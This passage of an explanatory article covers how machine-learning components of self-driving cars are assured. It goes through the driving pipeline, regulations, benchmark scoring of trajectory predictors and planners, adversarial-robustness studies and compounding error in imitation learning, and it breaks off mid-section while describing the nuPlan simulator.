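# How machine learning is assured in self-driving cars, and what the safety of general AI can take from it

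## What a self-driving car computes, and what it means to assure it

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that can complete a journey with nobody steering, braking or watching the road. The hardware and software that do this work are its automated driving system. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which sets the rules for approving such systems in the European Union, lists what the driving task includes: steering, accelerating and braking, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. The task does not include choosing the destination.

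Public service is fairly recent. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020 and later added San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund.)

Self-driving cars rely heavily on machine learning. To make a car recognise pedestrians, a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, often many millions of them, until the network's outputs match a large collection of labelled examples. No engineer writes down the rule the network uses. Assuring such a system means giving other people good grounds for believing it is safe enough for its intended use. Engineers developed assurance methods for systems like brakes and aircraft controls, where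 someone could state in advance what each part should do.

### A pedestrian steps out

In an invented but ordinary case, a car travels at 36 km/h (10 metres per second) along a street lined with parked vehicles, and a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead. Under the Commission's regulation, the time to collision for crossing paths is the distance to the other party's line of movement divided by the car's speed, here 20 ÷ 10 = 2 seconds. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs v²/2a = 100/12, or about 8.3 metres, to stop. That leaves 11.7 metres, or just under 1.2 seconds, for everything that has to happen before the brakes take effect.

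Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) describe the general pattern of autonomous systems as "sense-understand-decide-act" in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the report of a seminar of safety and machine-learning specialists. In a car, the usual stages are perception, motion prediction, planning and control.

Perception starts with pixels from cameras and a cloud of points from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Neural networks turn these into a list of objects, each with a type, a position, a size, a speed and a degree of confidence. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) describes a typical architecture with eight separate vision components at this stage. Their outputs go to one module that merges them and another that works out where the car is. In our example, only a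 shoulder and a leg show at first, so the new entry might be "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.6, rising to 0.95 a few frames later. Before the shoulder and leg show, the list has no entry for the pedestrian, because cameras cannot detect anything hidden behind another vehicle, however well the networks are trained.

Motion prediction takes the object list from the last few moments, usually with a map of the lanes and crossings, and returns several possible paths for each road user, each with a probability. For the pedestrian, these might be 0.7 for walking on across the road, 0.2 for stopping at the edge of the van and 0.1 for turning back. These probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated. Under the National Academies' test, if a system gives a probability of 0.99 that its set of likely destinations contains the pedestrian's true one, the set must contain it 99 percent of the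 time. When a person came into view only a third of a second ago, the system has very little past movement to predict from.

The planner receives the predicted paths, the map and the route, and chooses the car's own path and speed. It might choose to brake in its lane, or to brake and move left if the oncoming lane is empty. It outputs a series of positions, each with a time. A sensible planner also accounts for uncertainty. The National Academies argue that if the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and move closer until it can. Similarly, a cautious planner would have slowed beside the van before anybody appeared. Halving the speed to 18 km/h cuts the braking distance to a quarter, about 2 metres.

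Control turns the planned path into steering angles and brake pressure many times a second, and corrects for a wet road or a slope. Developers can build this stage with standard control methods, learned ones or a mixture, and they have the same choice for the planner.

The cycle then repeats with new sensor data. Within a cycle, each stage receives only the output of the stage before it. If perception has merged the pedestrian into the outline of the van, the planner can't detect her, because it doesn't receive the camera pixels.

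### One network instead of four stages

Engineers call the design above modular because they choose the stages and define what passes between them. An end-to-end design replaces these stages with a single network that turns sensor data into a path. Developers typically train the network on recordings of human driving that pair sensor data with the path the driver took.

A single network is attractive because it doesn't lose information in hand-offs between components. An object list may leave out a pair of feet visible under the van or an open sliding door. Each is a hint that somebody is about to step out, and a single network can learn to slow down for it.

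An end-to-end network gives engineers less to inspect than a modular system does. When a modular car brakes too late, engineers can use the log to find which stage failed. They might find that perception detected the pedestrian in time but prediction wrongly had her standing still. The record from an end-to-end network contains inputs and paths, with only unlabelled numbers in between. A team also cannot set separate targets for detecting pedestrians and planning around them, so it has to test much more of the system as one piece.

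In practice the two designs overlap. Developers can train one large network to plan a path from sensor data and still have it output an object list and predicted movements for people and checking software to inspect. How much assurance these extra outputs give depends on whether the network actually bases its path on them, since it could list a pedestrian correctly and still plan as though she were absent.

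### Who is driving, and where

Whether a late detection leads to a crash depends partly on whether a human is supposed to be watching. The usual scale of driving automation comes from the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. General Motors' SuperCruise and Ford's BlueCruise are examples. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, sets approval rules for such systems, which it calls "driver control assistance systems". At Level 3, the human may stop supervising in specified conditions but must sit in the driver's seat and respond when the system prompts them. A Level 4 system, such as Waymo's taxis use, does all the driving under certain conditions with no human supervision. A Level 5 system would drive without human input under all conditions,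 but IIHS says no such vehicle exists yet.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) makes explicit that, from Level 3 upwards, avoiding crashes is part of the system's job. The *Taxonomy* assigns a level by the role that the design gives to the user, the system and the rest of the vehicle, regardless of what each actually does on a given day. Levels describe how driving is divided among the three, not how well it is done, so a Level 4 car can still drive badly.

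The "certain conditions" are called the operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, times of day and traffic for which the designers built the system. Restricting the domain is one of the strongest safety measures, since a car that never leaves dry city streets does not have to handle snow on a motorway. But the car has to detect when it is leaving the domain. The National Academies describe a system for freeways in daylight and good weather that would use satellite positioning to locate itself and computer vision to check for fog or rain. If a learned component does this checking, it will sometimes be wrong, so the restriction is only as reliable as that component.

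A car that cannot go on needs a fallback. The European regulation calls this a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable and stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, lists mechanical breakdown, failure of the automated driving system and departure from the operational design domain among the reasons for such a stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the options in draft UN guidance include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. These outcomes are very unequal, since a car stopped in a live lane is an obstacle for everybody behind it.

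Remote assistance deals with some of the consequences. Under the European Commission's definitions, a remote intervention operator may request a safe stop, confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the car stands still, or change the route. After a safe stop, the operator may also ask the system to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. The automated driving system does the driving throughout. This help is valuable when a car has stopped in front of confusing roadworks, but it comes too late in the pedestrian's case, where only 1.2 seconds are available.

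### Hazard, risk and acceptable risk

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a car driving towards a spot where a person hidden behind a van may step out. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Slowing down beside the van doesn't remove the hazard, but it makes harm less likely and less severe, because the car is more likely to stop in time and would hit the person less hard if it didn't. Safety engineers first list hazards and their causes, then estimate the risk of each hazard to find where safeguards matter most.

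No car is free of risk, so regulators have to decide how much is acceptable. Under the European regulation, risk is unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain. The rules that a UN vehicle-standards forum approved in June 2026 instead require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still listed the UN Regulation on automated driving systems as a draft. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

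A car can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. The average for manually driven vehicles includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a system might beat that average and still hit a pedestrian whom a competent driver would have avoided. Read literally, the word "overall" in the European text would also let a large gain for passengers offset a small loss for pedestrians.

### Why a written specification does not settle the matter

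Conventional software assurance works from requirements. For anti-lock brakes, an engineer can require the system to release pressure within a set number of milliseconds once a wheel slips by a given amount. Others can trace that requirement to particular lines of code, then analyse and test them. The National Academies distinguish verification, which means checking whether the system was built to its specification, from validation, which means checking whether it was the right system for the purpose.

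For the pedestrian detector, anyone can write the requirement "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres", but the network receives pixels, and nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Troubitsyna and colleagues call the mapping between the meaning of a safety requirement and its implementation in a network an open challenge. The training examples take the place of a written functional specification, but they can never cover every combination of camera image and lidar cloud, so the specification stays incomplete. Engineers rely on an input that lies between two training examples getting an output that lies between their labels, which some learning algorithms do not reliably produce. Reviewers can approve every line of the code that runs the network and learn almost nothing about whether it will detect a person in a grey coat beside a grey van.

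Assurance therefore depends mostly on testing, and the National Academies describe several ways in which testing can mislead. Training normally minimises the average error, which favours situations that are common in recorded driving over rare ones, such as a person stepping out from behind a van. A network can also learn a shortcut. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A pedestrian detector might rely on the stripes of a crossing in the same way, and if the test recordings share that pattern, its score will be misleadingly high.

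Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the situations it encounters. It arises when the training data include few examples from part of the operational design domain, when developers train on simulated scenes that differ from real ones, or when situations that used to be rare become common. Cars also encounter things that nobody has recorded, such as a new kind of scooter. Developers can add a component that flags unfamiliar inputs and test it on objects they held back from training. The test result holds only if future unfamiliar objects resemble those held back, and nobody can check that before the car is on the road.

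Even a perfectly measured error rate can't show that a car is safe, because safety belongs to the whole system. Troubitsyna and colleagues go as far as calling a "safety metric for ML" a contradiction in terms. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of a hundred. If the misses are scattered, little is lost, because the next frame arrives perhaps a twentieth of a second later, when the car has moved half a metre. But with the same error rate, the car hits a half-hidden person if the detector misses her in too many consecutive frames.

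### Broken parts, weak parts and wrong instructions

The car in the example can hit the pedestrian for quite different reasons, and they call for different evidence.

A connector to a self-driving car's front camera may work loose, or a disturbance may flip a bit in the memory that holds the network's numbers. The European Commission calls this kind of abnormal condition a fault, and if a component stops behaving as intended as a result, it calls that a failure. Protection against such malfunctions is called functional safety, and the classic remedies are duplicate hardware and self-checks.

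A self-driving car can also be unsafe when every part works as built. For example, low sun may shine into the camera and make the detector miss a pedestrian for half a second. An identical new camera or a second copy of the same network would not help, but more varied training data or an additional kind of sensor may. The regulation calls this problem a functional insufficiency and covers it under operational safety, along with fog, shadows and foreseeable mistakes by other people. The car industry has separate standards for faults and functional insufficiencies.

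The specification can also be wrong. Suppose it requires the planner to keep to a speed limit of 50 km/h unless an object is in the lane. At that speed the braking distance grows to 16 metres, which leaves only 4 of the original 20 metres for sensing, detection and planning. The car covers those 4 metres in less than 0.3 seconds. Even if the sensors work, the detector responds at once and the planner follows the specification exactly, the car still cannot stop in time. This car would pass verification, and only someone who questions the requirement, in validation or after a crash, would find the mistake.

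With learned components, weak performance is hard to tell apart from wrong instructions. If a network misses a pedestrian stepping out between parked vehicles because its training data contain almost no such cases, the miss is an insufficiency of the network. But since the data also serve as the specification, it is equally fair to say the network was given the wrong instructions.

### What counts as evidence

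No single method covers all of this, so developers and regulators gather several kinds of evidence. Developers score prediction and planning models on recorded driving in open-loop tests, where the model's output does not change what happens next. They also run the models in closed-loop simulations, which respond to the model's output. Some engineers prove mathematical guarantees for parts of the system, or add a runtime monitor, a simpler component that checks the main system's output and can override it. Engineers also run hardware experiments to test whether the networks still give correct answers on time on the car's own computer. Once the cars are on public roads, crash rates, investigators' findings and recalls provide further evidence. A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

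People concerned with general AI, meaning systems such as large language models that are not built for one task, study self-driving cars because the field has already deployed learned systems among the public and regulators collect reports of the crashes. California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report crashes since 2014, and the federal road-safety regulator introduced a similar requirement in 2021. Companies don't have to report the miles they drive, however, so the crash reports alone don't give a crash rate. IIHS notes that Waymo is the only one of these companies that volunteers its driverless mileage.

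## Prediction and planning models scored on recorded driving

The cheapest way to test a predictor or a planner is to use recorded driving. Cars with sensors record ordinary traffic, and software turns the recordings into tracks, which give each road user's position several times a second. In an open-loop test, researchers give a model only the first few seconds of a scene and measure how far its output is from what people actually did next.

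### From tracks to possible paths

Argoverse 2, a widely used public dataset, holds 250,000 scenes from six cities. A predictor receives 5 seconds of history, sampled ten times a second, and has to predict the next 6 seconds (*PanguMotion*, 2026). On the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, it receives only about 1 second of history and has to predict the next 8 seconds. Waymo's training set alone has 486,995 scenes (*UniMotion*, 2026).

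The history lists each road user's position, velocity, heading and type at every time step. The map is a set of lines made of points, with labels such as lane type. Many predictors also receive the state of the traffic lights.

The network turns each track and each piece of map into a vector, which is a list of numbers. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) uses 128 numbers per vector. For each road user, attention layers then compare its vector with those of its neighbours, compute weights that add up to 1, and add the weighted average of the neighbours' vectors to its own. For a car waiting to turn left, most of the weight might fall on the lane it would turn into and on an oncoming car, and almost none on a van parked 60 metres behind. The network learns how to set the weights in training, which only rewards lower prediction error.

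*MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) uses separate attention steps for a road user's own past, the map, the neighbours and the alternative futures. It predicts each path in short segments. After each one, it moves its reference point to the segment's end, gathers the lanes and road users around that point, and predicts the next, much as a language model adds one word at a time.

A prediction model usually outputs six possible paths, with probabilities that sum to 1. Each recording contains only one future, so training all six paths to match it would make them nearly identical. A common rule, "winner takes all", therefore corrects only the path that came closest, but several of the other five may then duplicate each other. *Mode-as-Sequence* puts the paths in order, picks the earliest one that comes close enough to the recording, and raises its confidence while lowering the others'. Under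 either rule, the recording can't show whether the remaining paths were reasonable.

### Predicting several road users together

Separate predictions for each road user can contradict each other. If an oncoming car and a cyclist have six possible paths each, there are 36 combinations, and five road users have 6⁵ = 7,776. Many of these combinations put two vehicles in the same place at the same time. A joint predictor instead outputs six versions of the whole scene. Each version has one path for every road user and a single score, so a version in which the car turns can also have the cyclist braking.

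Results also depend on which predictions training corrects. In examples from *IMR* (2026), correcting each road user's best path separately gave varied but less accurate predictions, while correcting only the best whole scene gave predictions so similar that none matched what happened. *IMR* combines both kinds of correction and reports an improvement of 0.06 over the previous best method on Argoverse 2's multi-agent benchmark.

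### Planners that imitate drivers

A planner trained by imitation works much like a predictor, except that it outputs the path of the car itself. Training reduces the distance between the planner's path and the recorded driver's. The planner also needs a route or a command such as "turn left". Developers like this method because recordings are plentiful and nobody has to specify how bad a small delay is compared with a hard brake. But a recording shows only what the driver did, not why. A driver who slowed beside a van may have noticed a pedestrian's feet or been looking for a parking space.

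Some planners keep an explicit predictor. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026), for example, samples possible futures for the surrounding vehicles and uses those samples to plan. It tests its paths against recorded ones at 1, 3 and 5 seconds. Two end-to-end research systems from 2023, UniAD and VAD, plan from camera images but still detect objects and build a map along the way.

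Vision-language-action planners start from a model already trained on images and text. Developers then train it further to output a driving path, sometimes after a written description of the scene. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the rules for a benchmark that opened in 2025, attributes the interest in these planners to the world knowledge and reasoning that language models bring. That could help in scenes that driving data hardly cover, such as roadworks during a marathon. But the path may not depend on the description, as with any extra output of an end-to-end network.

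### How the scores work

The basic measure is displacement, the straight-line distance between a predicted position and the true one. For a path with predicted positions p₁ … p_T and true positions s₁ … s_T:

- Average displacement error (ADE) = (1/T) Σ ‖p_t − s_t‖
- Final displacement error (FDE) = ‖p_T − s_T‖

When a model predicts K paths, benchmarks usually report minADE and minFDE, the errors of whichever path came closest, regardless of its probability. The miss rate is the share of scenes in which none of the K paths came close enough. On Argoverse 2, a path is close enough if it ends within 2 metres of the true endpoint (*HiMAP*, 2026). Waymo's limits grow with time and speed. Its *Interaction Prediction* rules allow a prediction of where a fast car will be in 8 seconds to be off by up to 3 metres sideways and 6 metres lengthways. An urban lane is about 3.7 metres wide, so a prediction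 can be off by most of a lane without counting as a miss.

Suppose our car approaches a junction at 10 metres per second and another car comes the other way. The predictor gives a probability of 0.9 that the other car will go straight on and 0.1 that it will turn across us. The other car turns, and after 3 seconds it is 12 metres further along and 12 metres to the side. The predicted turn ends 0.3 metres from that point. The predicted straight path ends 30 metres along, so its error is √(18² + 12²), or about 21.6 metres. The minFDE is the smaller of the two errors, 0.3 metres, which is an excellent score and does not count as a miss.

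Suppose the planner weights its braking by probability. The straight path requires no braking and the turn requires 6 metres per second squared, so the planner brakes at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 metres per second squared. If the paths cross 20 metres ahead, our car gets there at √(100 − 2 × 0.6 × 20), or about 8.7 metres per second, having slowed only from 36 km/h to 31. Braking at the full 6 metres per second squared would have stopped it in 8.3 metres.

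A better planner would weigh harm as well as probability. It would brake hard if its designer rated a collision as more than ten times as bad as a needless hard stop, and any sensible designer would set the ratio far higher. But it would then also brake hard, with traffic behind it, for the nine cars in ten that go straight on. So this planner also needs accurate probabilities, which minFDE doesn't measure. The minFDE would still be 0.3 metres if the predictor had given the turn a probability of 0.0001.

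Argoverse 2 partly addresses this with the Brier-weighted error, which adds (1 − p)² to the final error, where p is the probability the predictor gave the closest path. In the example, the predictor gave the turn a probability of 0.1, so the score is 0.3 + 0.81 = 1.11. With a probability of 0.9, it would be 0.31. The penalty can't exceed 1, so a predictor that gives the turn almost no probability scores at most 0.19 worse than one that gives it 0.1.

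Waymo ranks entries by a form of mean average precision, which sorts predicted paths by confidence and gives a higher score when the most confident ones match the recording. Under Waymo's rules, only the order of the confidences counts. Squaring every probability, which would turn 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.81 and 0.01, would leave the score unchanged, but a planner that used those numbers would behave quite differently.

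### Who leads, and by how much

In October 2026, Xu and colleagues compared published predictors on the Argoverse 2 test set, leaving out combinations of several models. The strongest were DONUT and DeMo, with a minFDE over six paths of 1.16 and 1.17 metres and miss rates of 0.14 and 0.13. Xu and colleagues report similar results for their own model. When only the most probable path counts, the lowest final error is 3.74 metres, for DeMo. This second measure is closer to a planner's situation, because a planner doesn't know in advance which of the six paths will turn out to be right.

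DONUT's Brier-weighted error is 1.79, so the penalty for misplaced probability averages 0.63. A predictor that gave each of its six paths a probability of one sixth would have a penalty of (5/6)², or 0.69, which isn't much worse. This comparison may slightly understate the quality of DONUT's probabilities, because two of the six paths may describe the same turn at slightly different speeds and split the probability between them. Still, the probabilities seem much weaker than the paths.

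Average error across all road users can also understate the error for less common ones. For one predictor tested in *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026), the Brier-weighted average error over six paths was 1.32 across all road users and 1.51 for buses.

Waymo runs no formal competitions in 2026, but its leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page. In the results that *Mode-as-Sequence* collects for single road users, MTR v3 has the highest soft mean average precision, 0.497 out of 1, using lidar data and several models together. For two interacting road users, *Mode-as-Sequence* reports that its own model scores highest, at 0.298. In 38 percent of those pairs, none of the model's six joint predictions was within the limits for both road users.

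NAVSIM, a benchmark for planners, checks whether a planned path avoids collisions, makes progress and stays on the road, among other things. Wizwand, a website that aggregates benchmark results, lists a top score of 94.5 on the first version of NAVSIM but doesn't name the method that achieved it, so the figure needs confirmation.

### Deleting cars that shouldn't matter

A model with a low average error can still behave strangely in individual scenes. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people watch each 20-second segment of Waymo's validation data and mark every road user that might influence the recording car's driver. One mark was enough to count a road user as relevant, yet only 13 percent were relevant on average. The researchers then deleted all the others and had the predictors forecast the recording car's path again. The recorded path was still the right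 answer, so in principle the forecasts should not have changed.

The average minADE of one predictor, MultiPath++, rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because improvements in 43 percent of the scenes offset much of the increase in the others. The error in each scene changed by an average of 0.141 metres in either direction, or 37.5 percent of the original error. Across the models, the average change per scene was 25 to 38 percent. In a small number of scenes, the error changed by more than 1 metre, and sometimes by as much as 8 metres.

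Deleting the relevant road users instead changed the error by an average of 0.145 metres across models, hardly more than the 0.131 metres for the irrelevant ones. But there were many more irrelevant road users to delete, and when the researchers deleted equal numbers, removing the irrelevant ones changed the error by only 0.051 metres. So the predictors did distinguish between the two groups, but imperfectly. In some scenes they seemed to infer where the road ran from rows of other vehicles, although they had a map, and without those vehicles they predicted paths that didn't follow the road layout.

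Roelofs and colleagues found that randomly dropping stationary road users from the training scenes reduced one model's error on the original scenes from 0.900 to 0.819 metres. After this training, deleting road users from a scene changed the model's error by an average of 0.183 metres, down from 0.226.

### Cars driven to mislead

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, used an optimiser to find the changes to one vehicle's recorded history that would mislead a prediction model most. The changes moved the vehicle's recorded position by at most 1 metre at any point and kept its speed and acceleration within limits that a real car could follow. Over ten combinations of model and dataset, the average displacement error rose by 167 percent and the final error by 150 percent. In 62 percent of the attacks, the prediction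 was off by more than half a lane.

In one scene, another car drove straight on beside the self-driving car. After a change of at most half a metre to the other car's recorded path, the predictor forecast a lane change. The planning logic of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, would have responded by braking at 12 metres per second squared, twice as hard as in the junction example, and traffic behind could have hit the self-driving car.

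The attack requires very precise driving, and few people will try it. The result is more useful as a search for cases the models predict badly, because Zhang and colleagues note that a small share of ordinary driving has the same uneven acceleration. Map data reduced the error under attack by 31 percent for the one model they tested with and without it. Retraining with random alterations and smoothed tracks reduced the error under attack by 26 percent on average, but made predictions of ordinary driving 11 percent worse.

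Others soon found better trade-offs between performance on attacked and clean data. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a predictor on attacks in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, which improved its performance on attacked data by 46 percent and lowered its performance on clean data by 3 percent. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) showed that realistic attacks could make a simulated car leave the road or hit other vehicles.

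These numbers describe models from 2022 and earlier and shouldn't be applied to current predictors. Scoring methods have changed less than the models. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) found 17 papers on the subject. Most measured robustness with ADE and FDE, which the survey describes as insufficient to show what an attack does to the whole driving system. The Argoverse 2 comparison from October 2026 still uses only displacement errors and miss rates. A predictor that relied on parked cars could score well on all these metrics.

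### Planning with the cameras off

The most awkward result for planners came from Ego-MLP, a small network that received the car's own speed, acceleration and turning angle and a command such as "turn left". It had no information about the road or anybody on it. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared it with UniAD and VAD on nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore. The figures below are averages over 1, 2 and 3 seconds. A collision means that the planned path overlaps another road user's recorded position, and a curb crossing means that it crosses the edge of the road.

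| Planner | Distance from driver's path (m) | Collisions (%) | Curb crossings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| VAD with blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |

Ego-MLP planned the paths closest to those the human drivers took. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, it detected nothing, but its planned paths were only about 9 centimetres further from the drivers'. When they kept the original images and halved the speed given to VAD, its error rose from 0.37 to 3.19 metres. Evidently VAD's paths depended mostly on the car's current motion. Relying on current motion usually works in nuScenes, because the car drives straight in 73.9 percent of the data.

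The curb-crossing rate, which Li and colleagues introduced, separates the planners with perception from Ego-MLP. It also revealed a drawback of an optional last step in UniAD that moves the path away from other road users. In the version they tested, this step lowered collisions from 0.62 to 0.51 percent but raised curb crossings from 1.72 to 7.83 percent. The new measure is also flawed, because a planner that is given a speed of zero as input hardly moves and so rarely crosses a curb.

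Waymo's 2025 benchmark addresses both the easy scenes and the reliance on a single driver's path. It has 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long, with rare events such as a pedestrian falling off a scooter. Waymo's page says such events occur in less than 0.003 percent of daily driving, while the accompanying paper, *WOD-E2E* (2025), gives a figure of less than 0.03 percent. In each scene, human raters score three possible paths from 0 to 10. A planned path that stays close to one of these paths receives that path's score. Beyond a set distance, the score drops steeply, to a minimum of 4.

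This is an improvement, because a planner can now score well without copying the recorded driver. But the scoring floor produces odd results. A path 40 percent beyond the allowed distance from one rated a perfect 10 already gets a 4, the same score as a path into a wall, while a path that closely follows one the raters scored 2 gets a 2. The planner also still receives the car's past positions, from which it can work out the speed, so it can still use the old shortcut, though doing so raises its score less in unusual scenes.

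### A new city

A driving model trained in Boston faces distribution shift in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Boston recordings and ran it in simulated Singapore traffic, where it reached its goal in 42 percent of the scenes. They then trained it further by having copies of it drive among each other on Singapore's map, with typical speed limits and traffic density but no recordings of local drivers. The success rate rose to over 90 percent.

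Part of that gain is unsurprising, since the extra training rewarded the model for reaching its goal. A separate measure of how closely it drove like real people in Singapore also rose, from 0.679 to about 0.765, which is better evidence that the model had adapted. These were closed-loop tests of a driving model, so the percentages don't directly measure how well predictors perform. But Wang and colleagues cite earlier work, UniTraj, in which leading predictors with large training sets also struggled in new cities.

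*MoCAR* reports a more encouraging result, in which a predictor trained on Argoverse 2 did well on the older Argoverse 1 without further training. This shows some flexibility, since Argoverse 1 has shorter histories and shorter predictions. But its recordings come from Miami and Pittsburgh, which are also among Argoverse 2's six cities. The test from Boston to Singapore is more relevant to a company about to open a service in a new city, where scores from a city it already knows are weak evidence of performance.

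### When none of the paths is right

Predictors represent uncertainty by spreading probability over the paths they predict, and many also output a margin of error around each path. Developers can check calibration only over many cases, so the junction example alone can't show that a probability of 0.1 was wrong.

A predictor that is calibrated in a familiar city may not be calibrated in unfamiliar scenes. The six probabilities always sum to 1, which leaves no probability for any other path. On Argoverse 2, all six paths from the leading predictors end more than 2 metres from the true endpoint in roughly one scene in seven. In those scenes, a planner that treats the six paths as a complete list will leave room for the wrong movements. Conformal prediction can widen the predicted region until it contains the true path at a chosen rate, provided that new scenes resemble the ones used to set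 the width.

The predictor's inputs are also uncertain. Benchmarks usually provide an accurate map, but some cars build their maps from camera images as they drive. *Uncertainty Matters* (2026) supplies an estimate of the errors in such a map, so that the predictor can give less weight to uncertain lane edges.

### How far an open-loop score reaches

Open-loop tests are good at finding faults. If a new version of a predictor misses turns that the old version caught, developers learn this within hours by running both on the same recorded scenes, without putting anyone at risk. These misses are strong evidence of a fault because the turns really happened. A good score is much weaker evidence that a model works well, and a planner that scores better can even drive worse.

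Suppose a recorded driver passes the parked van from the earlier example at 36 km/h and nobody steps out. A planner that slows to 18 km/h in case somebody does will be up to 15 metres behind the driver after 3 seconds, so it will have a large displacement error, while a planner that copies the driver will score almost perfectly. Unless the recording includes a pedestrian stepping out, the score penalises the caution that would have saved one.

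Road users in a recording cannot react to the planner, so if it edges into a junction, the other cars neither brake nor swerve in response. Scoring on recordings also misses how the planner's small mistakes can add up once it steers. On the nuPlan benchmark, scores from this open-loop testing were a poor guide to closed-loop driving, in which the planner controls the car.

Most of the published Argoverse 2 methods listed in *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) also treat each scene independently. If the path that a predictor ranks as most likely for another vehicle switches several times a second between going straight and turning across the car's path, the predictor could still score well but make the car brake and release repeatedly.

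The recordings are also short. The Argoverse 2 test set has 24,984 scenes with 6 seconds to predict in each, or about 42 hours of traffic in total. Most human drivers go far longer than that without a serious crash, so even a perfect score couldn't show that a car crashes less often than they do.

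## Testing in simulation

A closed-loop simulation responds to the planner's actions, unlike a recording. Developers can also put the simulated car into situations too dangerous to stage on a road, and repeat them thousands of times.

### How small errors grow

An imitation planner learns from situations that human drivers got into. Suppose the car drifts 30 centimetres towards a row of parked vehicles. Human drivers seldom drift like that, so few training examples start from that position. The planner's next output is therefore less reliable and may take the car further off course.

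Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the planner errs at any one step, measured in situations the human driver would have reached. Let T be the number of steps, with a penalty of at most 1 for each step of bad driving. The expected extra penalty is then at most T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, which is 10 seconds at ten decisions a second, the bound is 10. If each error affected only its own step, the bound would be Tε, or 0.1.

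The square appears because an early error can spoil every later step. In the worst case, an error at the first step spoils 100 steps, an error at the second spoils 99, and so on. The sum 100 + 99 + … + 1 is 5,050, and multiplying it by the error rate of 0.001 gives an average of about 5 spoiled steps, fifty times as many as without compounding. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to examples in which the number of spoiled steps does grow with the square of T, so a better proof can't remove the square. The paper also shows that the number grows only in proportion to T when the planner rarely errs in the situations its own mistakes lead to and a good driver could recover from those situations within a few steps.

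Their training method, DAgger, is meant to address the first of these conditions. It lets the half-trained planner drive, records the situations it reaches, and adds the expert's action for each one to the training data. Ross and colleagues tried it on a racing game. On a real street, it would mean letting a poor planner drift towards parked vehicles, which is a good reason to do this kind of training in simulation.

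Steering is harder to analyse than a choice between a few moves, because a predicted steering angle never matches the expert's exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that with continuous actions like steering, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. The proof covers planners that learn only from expert recordings and whose output is a smooth function of the current situation. It uses specially constructed worst cases, so it doesn't show that a typical car drifts exponentially. In their experiments, planners that committed to 4 or 8 actions at a time drifted less. But at ten decisions a second, a car that commits to 8 actions can't react to anything new for up to 0.8 seconds, and the car in the pedestrian example must brake in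 less than 1.2 seconds.

### Rules against learning on nuPlan

nuPlan is a public simulator that starts from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each test lasts 15 seconds. The planner receives an accurate map and the true positions of all road users, so the test covers planning alone.

The other vehicles either replay their recorded tracks or react to the car. The reacting vehicles follow a formula from 2000, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM):

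acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ is its target speed, s is the gap to the vehicle ahead, and s* is a safety margin. The engineer also chooses a, the normal limit on acceleration, and the exponent δ. On an empty road, the last term vanishes and the vehicle speeds up until it reaches v₀. If the gap shrinks to half the margin, the last term is 4 and the vehicle brakes at more than three times a.

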